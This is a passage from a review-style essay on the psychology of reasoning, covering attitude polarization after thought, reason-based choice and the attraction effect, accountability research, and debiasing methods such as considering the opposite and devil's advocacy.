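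Tesser reported in 1976 that the effect is much smaller if the object is present while people think about it. Mercier and Sperber call this a reality check. The coherence explanation easily accommodates the result, since it is harder to imagine convenient qualities in something in plain view. A person preparing for an argument would still have an opponent in mind even with the object present, so Mercier and Sperber's account needs a further assumption, such as that people avoid arguments anyone could refute by looking.

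Evidence on commitment seems to favour Mercier and Sperber. They cite experiments, including one by Millar and Tesser in 1986, in which people who were committed to an opinion became much more extreme when they thought about it. Psychologists call this bolstering. The argumentative theory predicts it, because someone who has stated an opinion is under more pressure to justify it than to abandon it. But the coherence explanation can also account for the result. If commitment keeps a person's overall attitude fixed, only her other beliefs can change, and they can only change in its favour.

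The results of Eunjou Min's 2005 doctoral dissertation, which covered 204 participants' attitudes to alcohol and food, are harder for the argumentative theory to explain. Thinking alone made attitudes slightly more extreme, whereas analysing the reasons for them made them slightly less so. If silent thinking hardens opinions because people are looking for reasons, a direct request for reasons should harden them at least as much. Perhaps people who analyse their reasons also notice some on the other side, and thinking of counter-reasons reduces overconfidence. That would fit the essay studies, in which the direction of the arguments mattered, but it would also mean that people sometimes look for reasons on both sides.

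A more direct test would give all participants the same time to think alone, but tell half of them that they will have to defend their opinion to someone who disagrees. Mercier and Sperber's account predicts that this half's opinions will become more extreme than the others'. The coherence explanation gives no reason to expect a difference.

### Repeating and rating an attitude

People may also become more extreme just by repeating their attitude to themselves. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) propose this as a simpler explanation of Tesser's results, since there is evidence that repeatedly expressing an attitude strengthens it. They admit having no direct evidence that people silently repeat their attitudes while thinking, and an earlier study by Powell and Fazio found no effect of repetition on extremity. Brauer (1995) cites experiments from the early 1970s in which repeated exposure to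 an object alone made attitudes towards it more extreme.

According to the more recent *Rating our certainty*, asking people how sure they are can also make their subjective judgments more extreme, perhaps especially when they get no feedback and don't have to answer to anyone. On questions with a correct answer, it may make them more cautious. People don't need reasons to rate their confidence, so the more extreme judgments can be explained without assuming that people rehearse a defence or invent new beliefs.

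In *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011) accept the traditional explanation that extra time lets people produce more thoughts supporting their own side, but argue from three experiments that how people regard those thoughts also matters. On their view, counting arguments, as the essay studies did, leaves out part of the process.

### Who becomes more extreme

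Mercier and Sperber report that thinking hardens opinions only in people who know something about the subject. This seems to conflict with Tesser and Cowan's finding that the effect disappeared when participants had more facts. Both findings can be true if general knowledge lets people fill in missing details and particular facts limit what they can fill in. A football fan who knows little about a new player can imagine a good deal about him, because she knows what players are like. Once she has watched him for a season, she can invent less about him.

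For an opinion to harden, a person's values must also favor the same side. Someone who cares about both free speech and protecting people from insult will probably find reasons for and against a ban on offensive posters, and thinking longer may not move her to either side. Liberman and Chaiken studied this kind of value conflict. A recent review, *Intraindividual Conflicts Reduce the Polarization of Attitudes*, supports the condition and discusses such conflicts as a possible way to moderate extreme attitudes. This limit fits both explanations, because a person with conflicting values has neither a clear side to defend nor a consistent set of beliefs to build on.

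Researchers have had less success predicting who is most susceptible. Lassiter and Apple (1998), in *Need for cognition and thought-induced attitude polarization*, describe conflicting findings on need for cognition, meaning how much someone enjoys thinking. One set of studies found more polarization among people who enjoyed thinking, and another found the opposite. Lassiter and Apple examined whether participants were responding to cues about what the experimenters wanted. Min found that need for cognition made no difference to the effect.

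*Cognitive complexity and the affects of thought on attitude change* tested a prediction from Tesser's explanation, that cognitively complex people, who judge others in more elaborate ways, would be more likely to become extreme after thinking. With the first description they were as likely as other people to become extreme, and with the second they were less likely. The study concludes that the effect may be weaker and less general than Tesser's work had suggested.

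The experiments at the centre of this debate date from 1973 to 1991, and some were small. Tesser and Cowan had only 16 participants in each combination of adjectives and activity, and their overall result barely passed the usual statistical test. Min found a small effect of thinking in a sample three times as large, so it is probably safer to expect a small effect than the half-point shift Tesser and Cowan found.

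*Lionizing those who Agree and Demonizing those who Disagree* (2022) extends the idea to political opponents. Participants gave their view on abortion. Some then listed five personality traits that supporters of legal abortion might have and five that opponents might have, while the others wrote synonyms for traits that the experimenter supplied. Those who had imagined the traits ended up thinking better of people on their own side and worse of people on the other. The more extreme the traits they imagined, the more extreme their opinions were. They received no information about either group, so they must have supplied the material themselves, as the coherence explanation predicts. But most people also expect to have to defend their views on abortion, and the experiment measured attitudes towards the people in the dispute, not towards abortion.

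## Decisions and reasoning shaped by the need to justify

People sometimes have to defend their decisions as well as their opinions. Mercier and Sperber claim that the main role of reasoning in decision making is to prepare that defence. They therefore expect people to favour the option that is easiest to defend, a tendency called reason-based choice, which at least lets people justify their decision if it turns out badly.

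In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) had already made a similar proposal without any claim about evolution. They suggested that people who face a difficult choice look for reasons, or construct them, to settle the conflict and justify the choice to themselves and others. The proposal is hard to test when the reason only restates a preference. A shopper who buys a loaf because it tastes good can give that as her reason, but she would have bought it even if she had no need to justify the choice. To test the proposal, researchers need choices in which the best available reason has little to do with what the person likes.

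### The third beer

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found such a choice in a consumer research puzzle. One six-pack of beer costs $1.90 and has a quality rating of 65, and another costs $2.80 and has a rating of 75. A shopper can defend buying either by saying that price or quality matters more, but someone with other priorities may not be convinced. Now suppose the shop also sells a six-pack for $3.10 with a rating of 75. Nobody has a reason to want it, because the $2.80 beer is just as good and costs less. Decision researchers call this dominance. The $1.90 beer does not dominate the $3.10 one, because its quality is lower.

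When an option like this joins the pair, more people choose the one that dominates it, which researchers call the attraction effect. It conflicts with an assumption of most models of choice, called regularity. If P(x | S) is the probability that somebody picks x from the set of options S, then adding a further option z should never raise it:

P(x | S and z) ≤ P(x | S).

An extra beer may take customers away from the others, but it should not bring them any.

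Simonson proposed that the useless $3.10 beer gives the shopper a reason to choose the $2.80 one. The $2.80 beer is better than the $3.10 one however anyone weighs price against quality, so this reason is especially useful to people who must defend their choice to others whose tastes they don't know. But it doesn't show that the $2.80 beer is better than the $1.90 one, which is what the shopper has to decide.

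Simonson tested this on 372 students in marketing courses at three American universities. He promised some of them that their choices would stay confidential. He told the others that a booklet would list everyone's choices by name, that the class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify their own. Some students saw only two options, and others also saw a third that one of the two dominated. In the table, the first figure is an option's share when it dominated the third option, and the second is its share when the other option did.

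| Option | Confidential choices | Students expecting to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, $1.90, quality 65 | 42%, 26% | 44%, 11% |
| Beer, $2.80, quality 75 | 67%, 57% | 87%, 53% |
| Car, 24 miles per gallon, ride quality 83 | 59%, 29% | 65%, 17% |
| Car, 33 miles per gallon, ride quality 73 | 69%, 31% | 83%, 34% |

The gap between the two figures averages about 24 percentage points for confidential choices and 41 for choices the students expected to justify. Simonson also fitted a model in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^v, where

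v = 0.82U + 1.17D + 0.44HD.

U measures how well the option suits the student, given how important she had said each attribute was. D is 1 if the option dominates another and 0 if it doesn't, and H is 1 if the student expected to justify her choice. If two options suit a student equally well but only one dominates another option, dominance multiplies her odds of choosing that one by e^1.17, or about 3.2, when nobody will know her choice, and by e^1.61, or about 5, when she expects to justify it.

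The students in the second group did not expect much scrutiny, rating the likelihood of having to justify their choices to the class at 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.2 in the confidential group. Expecting to justify raised the share of the $2.80 beer from 67% to 87% when it dominated, but raised the share of the $1.90 beer only from 42% to 44% when it dominated, so the appeal of dominance alone does not explain the effect. Simonson suspects that students thought the class would approve of someone who bought the better beer.

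His second test asked 100 psychology students to predict how the class would judge each choice. They thought dominating options were easier to justify and less likely to draw criticism. In the third test, 21 graduate students thought aloud while choosing. Some began by saying that one attribute was more important and then picked the option that was best on it. Others reached the dominating option without such a rule. These students talked for longer and mentioned more often that the choice was difficult, and only 39% of their choices matched the priorities they had stated beforehand, compared with 82% for students who used the rule. One student had rated a supermarket's distance as 10 in importance and its variety as 4. The student first chose the nearest shop, but switched to another after noticing that it had more items than a third shop and was half a mile closer than that one.

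Simonson also predicted that an option would gain customers by being in the middle, for example by having neither the highest price nor the lowest quality. This compromise effect was large, raising an option's share by 17.5 points on average. But the effect was only 2.6 points larger among students who expected to justify their choices. That difference could easily be chance, although an earlier pilot with 147 students had found a reliable one. The psychology students' predictions may explain this. They thought choosing the middle option was less likely to draw criticism but not easier to justify, and some described people who keep choosing the middle as "wishy washy".

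### Numbers, photographs and diluted Kool-Aid

Researchers have reproduced the attraction effect dozens of times, mostly with options described by two numbers each. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one feature without a number. None of the studies, which had between 68 and 681 participants, produced the effect. In one, people tasted regular cherry and regular grape Kool-Aid, a soft drink. Adding a half-strength grape version cut the share who chose regular grape from 53% to 39%.

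The same researchers then kept the options constant and varied only how they presented them. People chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, and some also saw a slightly worse version of the risky one. When the chances of winning were printed as percentages, adding the worse gamble raised the share choosing the risky one from 14% to 28%. When the chances were drawn as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 24% without the worse gamble and 26% with it. Similarly, a bad television made a medium one more popular when numbers described the picture quality, but not when photographs showed it. Frederick and his colleagues also failed to reproduce the few published attraction effects that used more realistic products.

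Later work has not settled how far the effect extends. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) lists two more papers that raised doubts about its scope. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes it as robust when people choose by value, but inconsistent and sometimes reversed when they compare things by eye. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how the format of the options influences the effect.

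The importance of numbers partly fits the idea that people choose by reasons. "Same quality and 30 cents cheaper" is an easy reason to state, while two photographs of unequal quality do not provide one so readily. But numbers also make it easier to compare trade-offs, such as the price of each extra unit of quality, and a person could do this without thinking about how to justify her choice. The Kool-Aid result is harder to square with Simonson's explanation, because anybody can say that regular grape is better than watered-down grape, yet this reason attracted no one.

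### Reasons that cancel out

If people need a reason to choose, they may avoid an option when they have two good reasons for it that contradict each other. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked participants to imagine they had just played a game with a 50% chance of winning $200 and a 50% chance of losing $100, and could play it again. The second game is worth $50 on average. Most people accepted it if they had won the first, because they could lose no more than half their winnings, and most accepted it if they had lost, because it gave them a chance to recover. But most people who did not know whether they had won or lost refused.

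This conflicts with the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage stated in 1954. Someone who prefers x to y if an event has happened, and also if it has not, should prefer x to y when she doesn't know. Here the coin has already landed, and she would accept whether she had won or lost. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, argue that someone who doesn't know the result lacks a clear reason for accepting, because having money to spare and needing to recover a loss cannot both apply. In support, they found that knowing the result made no difference when the reason for accepting was the same after a win and after a loss. People also obeyed the principle once the researchers had made them aware of what they would prefer after each outcome.

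Majorities alone do not prove that individuals are inconsistent. If 60% of people would accept after a win and 60% after a loss, as few as 20% might accept in both cases. The other 80% would accept after only one of the two outcomes, so they could refuse when the outcome is unknown without violating the principle. To find out who violates it, researchers have to put all the versions to the same people, as Tversky and Shafir did in one form of the gamble experiment.

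Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, closely repeated the study with 890 people, and only one of the two problems replicated well. They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 when knowing the outcome makes no difference to people's choices and 1 when it completely determines them. For the gamble, V was 0.11, down from 0.26 in the original, and the margin of error included zero. In the other problem, a student has sat a hard exam and can buy a cheap holiday, decline it, or pay a small fee to put off deciding until the results arrive. A student who knows the result has a reason to take the holiday, either to celebrate passing or to recover from failing. One who doesn't know has neither reason, and is more inclined to pay the fee. Here V was 0.30, up from 0.22 in the original. The effect therefore seems to be real for at least one kind of decision, but the gamble usually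 used to illustrate it is a poor example.

### Sunk costs

The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing with something because one has already spent money, effort or time on it. The British and French governments, for example, kept paying for the supersonic airliner Concorde although they knew it would never make a profit. Nobody can recover what is already spent, so it should not affect the decision. Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton argue that people commit the fallacy because they rely too much on "do not waste" as a reason. Mercier and Sperber agree, citing evidence that people are less likely to commit it when they can justify the waste, and more likely to when they find it hard to justify changing course. They also report that young children and animals do not seem to make the mistake, which would be surprising if reasoning prevented it.

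The sunk-cost effect has replicated. In the 2014 Many Labs project, across 36 groups of participants, people were slightly more willing to sit through a football match in the freezing cold if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. Earlier evidence that animals do not show the effect has held up less well. In 2018 Brian Sweis and colleagues reported that mice and rats waiting for food were less willing to give up the longer they had already waited, even when the remaining wait was the same. Humans behaved similarly in a comparable task. Mice and rats do not justify their choices to anyone, so at least part of the tendency must come from something other than the need to justify. The experiments that made waste easier or harder to justify still suggest that reasons strengthen the tendency in people.

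### Choosing worse after giving reasons

People in the cases so far may have looked for reasons on their own, but the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) asked for them directly. They had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for a consumer magazine. Before rating the jams, some students listed their reasons for liking or disliking each one. Their ratings hardly agreed with the experts' (the average correlation was .11), while the other students' ratings agreed fairly well (.55). Wilson and Schooler argue that the qualities people can easily put into words are often not the ones that made them like the jam, and that the students adjusted their ratings to match the qualities they had written down.

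A student who disagrees with the experts about jam is not necessarily mistaken, because she may have different tastes. In a 1993 study, Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by letting students choose a poster to take home. Those who had to explain their preferences were less satisfied with their posters some weeks later. Reviewing this research, Mercier and Sperber add that attitudes people state after giving reasons predict their later behaviour less well, and that people who analysed their reasons became worse at predicting basketball results.

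Most of these supporting studies are variations on Wilson's idea rather than repeats of the jam experiment. Some also limit it. McMackin and Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but helped on a task that called for analysis. Ap Dijksterhuis went further than Wilson and claimed that people choose flats and cars best if they are distracted for a few minutes and think about the choice unconsciously. Other laboratories had trouble reproducing this, and a 2008 review by Acker found no overall advantage for unconscious thought. The review also found no advantage for a few minutes' deliberation over choosing immediately. Mercier and Sperber think this is striking because the task, with its clear lists of good and bad features, should have suited reasoning perfectly. But this is evidence only that reasoning did not help, and Wilson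 made the stronger claim that it does harm.

Reasons can also affect how people judge their own conduct. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2008) let participants choose who would do a short, pleasant task and who would do a long, hard one. Participants who gave themselves the easy task rated their decision as fairer than the people left with the hard task did. The difference disappeared when the experimenters kept participants' minds too busy to reason much during the rating. Mercier and Sperber conclude that the participants used reasoning to excuse themselves.

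### Arguing with oneself

In *Query theory*, a 2011 reply to Mercier and Sperber, Weber and Johnson describe a similar search for reasons that doesn't need an audience. In query theory, people often lack ready-made preferences and form them by recalling evidence for each option in turn. Recalling evidence for the first option temporarily suppresses memory of evidence for the others, an effect psychologists call output interference. People therefore find more evidence for whichever option they considered first, and choose according to the balance. Suppose someone could recall six reasons for either of two options if she considered it alone, but recalling reasons for one halves the number she can then recall for the other. The option she considers first will seem twice as well supported.

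The order in which people think of reasons often depends on the situation. Where the law treats people as organ donors unless they object, they tend to think first of reasons to donate, and more of them remain donors. The same process may explain the endowment effect, the tendency of owners to ask more for an object than buyers will pay. Owners think first of reasons to keep the object, while buyers think first of reasons to keep their money. In experiments from 2007, Johnson and his colleagues found that the price gap largely closed when people considered the reasons in the opposite order.

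Weber and Johnson regard the bias as mostly sensible, since a default option is usually there for good reasons and has done no harm so far. They also reinterpret a remark by Benjamin Franklin, quoted by Mercier and Sperber, about the human ability to find a reason for anything one wants to do. Franklin was arguing with himself. He was a vegetarian on a sea voyage and was tempted by the smell of frying fish. He recalled that the crew had found smaller fish inside when they cut the fish open, and he concluded that if fish ate one another, he could eat them.

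Output interference occurs only in the person who comes up with the reasons, because hearing someone else's reasons does not suppress one's own in the same way. Any similar bias in group discussion must therefore come from a different process. Output interference offers a rival explanation of one-sided search, as a by-product of memory rather than a feature of reasoning suited to persuasion. However, query theory alone gives no reason to expect that Simonson's students would be more drawn to dominating options when they had to answer to the class.

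### Answering to an audience

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to others, since the early 1980s. He proposed thinking of people as politicians. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his 1985 article, the comparison rests on the assumptions that people in every society have to account for their conduct and that they generally want the approval and respect of those they answer to. How they seek it depends on "who must answer to whom for what under what ground rules", as Tetlock put it in an interview with Beck (2017).

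Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested several of these circumstances in one experiment. Participants gave their thoughts and positions on controversial political issues. Some expected to remain anonymous, while others expected to justify themselves to a liberal, a conservative, or somebody whose views they didn't know. Some listed their thoughts before committing to a position and others afterwards. The researchers scored how many sides of an issue a participant acknowledged and how well the participant connected them. "The death penalty is wrong" would score low. A statement that the death penalty may deter some murders, but that courts make mistakes and so should reserve it for the clearest cases, would score higher.

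Participants who had not yet committed themselves and knew what the audience thought moved their stated views towards the audience's and did not think any harder. In the interview, Tetlock said that such shifts tend to reverse later. Uncommitted participants who did not know the audience's views acknowledged more sides of the issue. Tetlock calls this "pre-emptive self-criticism", because people look for objections before anyone can raise them. Participants who had already taken a position put their effort into defending it.

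The timing also matters for factual judgments. In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock gave participants the evidence in a murder case. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict were influenced most by whatever they read first. Those who learned before reading that they would have to justify it avoided this bias and remembered more of the evidence, but learning it only afterwards did not help. If accountability only made people more careful about what they said, the late warning should have worked too, so the early warning must have changed how they read the evidence. Tetlock also found that accountability made people less overconfident, and less likely to assume that an essay expresses its author's real opinion when someone else had assigned the topic and the side.

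After reviewing the experiments in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that only special kinds of accountability make people think more carefully and self-critically. People are most likely to do so if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason for asking, and cares about how people reach a judgment and not just which one. Lerner and Tetlock suggest treating thought as an internalized dialogue, which is close to Mercier and Sperber's view that people rehearse for challenges they expect.

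The review also explains why accountability reduces some errors and increases others. It helps when people have overlooked something they could have noticed with more effort. It makes no difference when they lack the necessary training, for example in statistics, because trying harder does not teach them the rules. It increases errors that come from choosing whatever looks easiest to justify, as with the attraction effect. In another experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, participants predicted students' grades from how many hours the students studied, along with facts unrelated to grades. Irrelevant facts usually make such predictions less extreme. Accountable participants gave these facts more weight than others did, presumably because they wanted to show that they had considered everything.

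### Answering for the method or for the result

An audience can judge people by how they reached a decision (process accountability) or by how well it turned out (outcome accountability). The graders who act as an audience for language models in training face the same choice. Until recently most of the evidence favoured process accountability. Someone who has to answer for the result of a failing project has a motive to keep putting money into it until it succeeds, while someone who has to answer only for her method can stop and explain why. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews this research and points out what it overlooks.

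One is that the experiments were short. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a 2017 study of a forecasting tournament, followed more than a thousand people who predicted world events over ten months. They were randomly assigned to be accountable for their method, their accuracy, both, or neither. Forecasters accountable for accuracy made better predictions than those accountable for method, and their lead grew over time. But those accountable for method shared knowledge more effectively, so other people who read their advice became more accurate. Accountability for both led to better accuracy than accountability for method alone, and better sharing than accountability for accuracy alone. In a long tournament, forecasters can learn from how their predictions turn out, which participants in a one-hour experiment cannot do.

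Even the benefits of process accountability have been hard to reproduce. In 2017 experiments by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, having to justify how they reached their judgments did not make people more accurate or improve their strategies. The researchers argue that process accountability may help only when people need to weigh all the available information, since its main effect is to make them use more of it.

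Professionals can also use more information without becoming more accurate, if they choose it to please someone. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. Agency staff usually know what their superiors and clients want to hear. In the laboratory, people think most carefully when they don't know their audience's views, but that situation is probably rare at work.

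### Persuading people or pleasing them

Much of this research would have found the same results if people only wanted to look good. When participants adopt the views of a known audience, they please it without persuading it. Under the argumentative theory we would expect the opposite, since people need arguments most when their listener disagrees. Mercier and Sperber can still explain the conformity through the second function they gave reasoning, justifying oneself, but the wish to be liked explains it at least as well and more simply.

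Bolstering fits the theory, but people would also defend an earlier statement just to avoid looking inconsistent. Pre-emptive self-criticism is harder for the theory to explain, because it expects speakers to be lazy about their own arguments until somebody objects. Participants who would meet their audience only once might reasonably prepare better arguments in advance. But Tetlock's participants also acknowledged the merits of conflicting views, whereas someone rehearsing a case should have produced points mainly for one side. Perhaps they showed no myside bias because they had not yet chosen a side.

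Simonson's results separate the two motives better because he asked about criticism and justification separately. People thought the dominating option was both safer from criticism and easier to justify, and it became more popular when students expected to have to justify their choice. People thought the middle option was safer but not easier to justify, and the same expectation had little or no reliable effect on its popularity. If the students had wanted only to avoid disapproval, both options should have become more popular. This favours the idea that people look for reasons they can state. The extra popularity of the better beer is evidence against it, since the students seem to have chosen that beer for the impression it would make.

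The attraction effect was weaker but still appeared when Simonson promised confidentiality. Concern for how they look to others does not alone give people a reason to justify a choice that nobody will see, unless they imagine an audience out of habit. Mercier and Sperber would say that people reason this way even in private because reasoning evolved for use in public. Query theory and explanations based on comparing numbers account for the private effect without appealing to an audience or to the idea that reasoning evolved for public use.

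## Considering the opposite, devil's advocates and real dissent

Accountability helps most when it makes people look for objections before anyone raises them. If people search mainly for reasons on their own side, as the argumentative theory holds, trying harder will give them more reasons of the same kind and leave them no less confident. Money and appeals to conscience, which would help if people were merely careless, should therefore do little good. Prompting people to look for reasons against their own view should help much more, and so should an opponent who supplies those reasons.

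In *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of attempts to reduce bias, Axt and To (2024) say the evidence that payment makes judgments less biased is weak. They suggest that payment helps when people know what to do but make little effort, and that it does nothing, or does harm, when people don't know the right method or already want to do well.

### Paying for accuracy and explaining what to compare

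Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, tested both money and advice on the same task, in three preregistered experiments with about 200 people each. Participants played doctors treating 30 patients with an invented disease. They decided whether to give each patient a new drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. The drug was useless, since 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. At the end, participants rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 0.

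Participants who want to cure people tend to treat nearly everyone. Someone who treats 27 of the 30 patients will see about 19 of those 27 recover, which looks impressive, but will have only three untreated patients for comparison. The habit resembles the positive test strategy in Wason's number problem.

In the first two experiments, the researchers offered some participants a bonus of up to £2, on top of a £1 fee, that shrank by two pence for every point of error. The bonus made no detectable difference to the ratings, whether participants heard about it just before rating or before seeing any patients. In the first experiment, the data were about six times as likely if the bonus had no effect as if it had one, and in the second about five times as likely.

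In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the bonus with advice. They asked some participants to find out whether the drug worked, described the usual mistake, and explained that they needed to compare recovery with and without treatment. These participants gave the drug less often and rated it as less effective, although the advice accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The advice gave participants both a new goal and a method, so the experiment can't show which helped. Since nobody had an opinion to defend, the results show that the direction of search matters but not why people search in one direction.

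### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested how the direction of people's search for reasons affects their confidence. Participants answered two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that they were right. People are usually overconfident on such questions; in earlier studies, about 20% of the answers they called certain were wrong.

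The researchers measured overconfidence as the average probability people stated minus the proportion they got right. They also used a calibration score,

C = (1/N) Σ nₖ (pₖ − cₖ)²,

where nₖ is the number of answers to which people gave the probability pₖ, cₖ is the proportion of those answers that were right, and N is the total number of answers. A perfect score is 0. Somebody who always says 0.9 and is right 75% of the time scores (0.9 − 0.75)², or 0.0225.

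In the first experiment, 73 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way, then ten more after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each option. In the second, 200 people answered 30 ordinary questions, then 30 more on which they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then stated a probability.

| Reasons participants wrote | Overconfidence without and with reasons | Calibration score without and with reasons |
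|---|---|---|
| Every reason for and against both options | .091, .028 | .022, .005 |
| One reason for their answer | .098, .094 | .020, .018 |
| One reason against their answer | .074, .052 | .015, .009 |
| One reason for and one against | .067, .057 | .012, .006 |

When people wrote a reason supporting their answer, almost nothing changed, presumably because they think of such reasons anyway. That task also took extra work, so effort alone does not explain the gains in the other groups. Listing every reason produced one of the best calibration scores the researchers had ever seen. People became less confident, and their share of right answers rose from 63% to 67%.

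The evidence that writing a single opposing reason helps is weaker than later summaries suggest. The group that did so had a reliably better calibration score, but its drop in overconfidence could easily be chance. The calibration score of the group that wrote one supporting and one opposing reason improved by the same amount, .006, yet Koriat and colleagues did not count this as a significant effect. The first experiment is stronger evidence for the remedy. Every participant in it answered the ordinary questions first, so practice could have affected the results, but the researchers checked for practice effects in the second experiment and found none.

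The first experiment also shows a limit of the method. People's confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the reasons they had written for it (a correlation of .56), but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons they had written against it (.00). Writing objections seems to have made people more cautious in general, while they still judged each question by the reasons for their own answer.

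### "Be fair" and "consider the opposite"

According to the argumentative theory, asking people to be fair should help little, because those who want to be fair usually believe they already are. Telling them what to look for should help more. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared the two instructions in two experiments. One concerned new evidence on social issues, as in the earlier death-penalty study. The other concerned how people test their impressions of someone's personality, for example by asking a supposed extravert mostly about parties.

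The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They led others to consider the opposite, either by instructing them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. When participants judged evidence, this meant asking themselves whether they would have thought as highly of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did in both of Lord and colleagues' experiments, which had only 150 participants in total. A wish to please the experimenters doesn't easily explain this result, because telling participants to "be unbiased" makes the experimenters' aim more obvious, yet it worked less well.

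Researchers have since used the method on other biases, including anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number somebody has just mentioned. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, found in a real-world setting that experts who listed arguments against such a number were less swayed by it. In a second study, the effects of the number and the arguments added together, which suggests that the arguments offset the number's effect without removing it.

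Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, argue from three experiments that explaining any plausible alternative outcome, not only the exact opposite, reduces bias because it leads people to imagine several possibilities. People can also supply the disagreement themselves. In one experiment that Axt and To describe, participants estimated quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, then guessed what somebody else would say. The average of the two guesses was more accurate when they imagined somebody who disagreed with them than when they imagined somebody who agreed.

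These successes fit the argumentative theory, but they also fit other accounts. Koriat and colleagues predicted theirs from a bias in how people search memory, without mentioning an audience, and query theory would predict much the same. The argumentative theory's more distinctive claim is that people will find objections more easily when someone else supplies them.

### Appointed advocates and real dissenters

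Thinking of objections to one's own answer is hard. Koriat and colleagues asked 66 people for a reason against their own answer, and had to exclude 11 who wrote only or mostly reasons for it. An opponent doesn't have this difficulty, and a group in which everyone agrees can appoint one, called a devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether an appointed opponent does as much good as one who really disagrees.

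Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment comparing real dissent with a devil's advocate. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant on a low sum. The third either agreed too or argued for a high sum. When the third dissented, participants learned either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were the same. Afterwards participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted how many were the participants' own and how many repeated other people's points or the case materials.

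Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in their earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly led people to find more support for what they already thought. Participants in that study did not know what the advocate believed, so the researchers ran a second one in which the advocate's own opinion matched the assigned role, contradicted it, or remained unknown. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, and a real dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate.

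One possible explanation is that sincere disagreement is itself evidence. If someone with the same facts honestly reaches another conclusion, a participant has reason to wonder whether she missed something, but she has no such reason if the person is following instructions. By this explanation, though, an advocate known to believe the assigned position should do as well as a real dissenter, and that advocate did worse. Assigning the role seems to weaken the arguments, perhaps because listeners attribute them to the assignment.

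Nemeth gave another explanation in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She argues that sincere dissenters stimulate other people's thinking, whereas nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. A devil's advocate has no view to give up, so they can't be won over. She also argues that a sincere dissenter helps even when wrong, because a majority gets its power from being unanimous.

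Nemeth's results are awkward for the argumentative theory's claim that listeners judge arguments purely on their merits, because identical arguments should then get the same hearing. They fit better with its claim that people reason mostly when they expect a challenge. An appointed advocate presents a case that nobody in the room has to believe, and listeners can dismiss it without working out a reply. Sincerity may also matter less when an argument amounts to a proof. The Paris students who read a printed solution to a trick problem changed their minds without meeting its author, but no one can prove how much compensation is right.

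Organizations also use more formal versions of dissent. In devil's advocacy, someone criticizes the group's plan. In dialectical inquiry, the group debates that plan against a rival one built on opposite assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a complex planning task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). The groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer to make their plans. The comparison doesn't show whether either kind of role-play works better than ordinary discussion or a colleague who actually disagrees.

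### Where the remedies fail

Asking people for many counter-reasons can do less good than asking for a few. Considering the opposite may work because people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can imagine it, an explanation Axt and To describe. If so, an outcome that is hard to imagine will seem unlikely. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that they had known the outcome all along, while listing only two did not have this effect.

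The alternative must also be believable. In another experiment that Axt and To describe, participants looked at data showing no link between a taste for risk and success as a firefighter. Some then explained why a link might exist, and others also explained a second possibility. The second group read the data more accurately, but a follow-up suggested that the benefit disappears if the second possibility is implausible. Similarly, when Koriat and colleagues asked for one reason for an answer and one against it, the reason against often only qualified the reason for, so it did little to challenge the answer.

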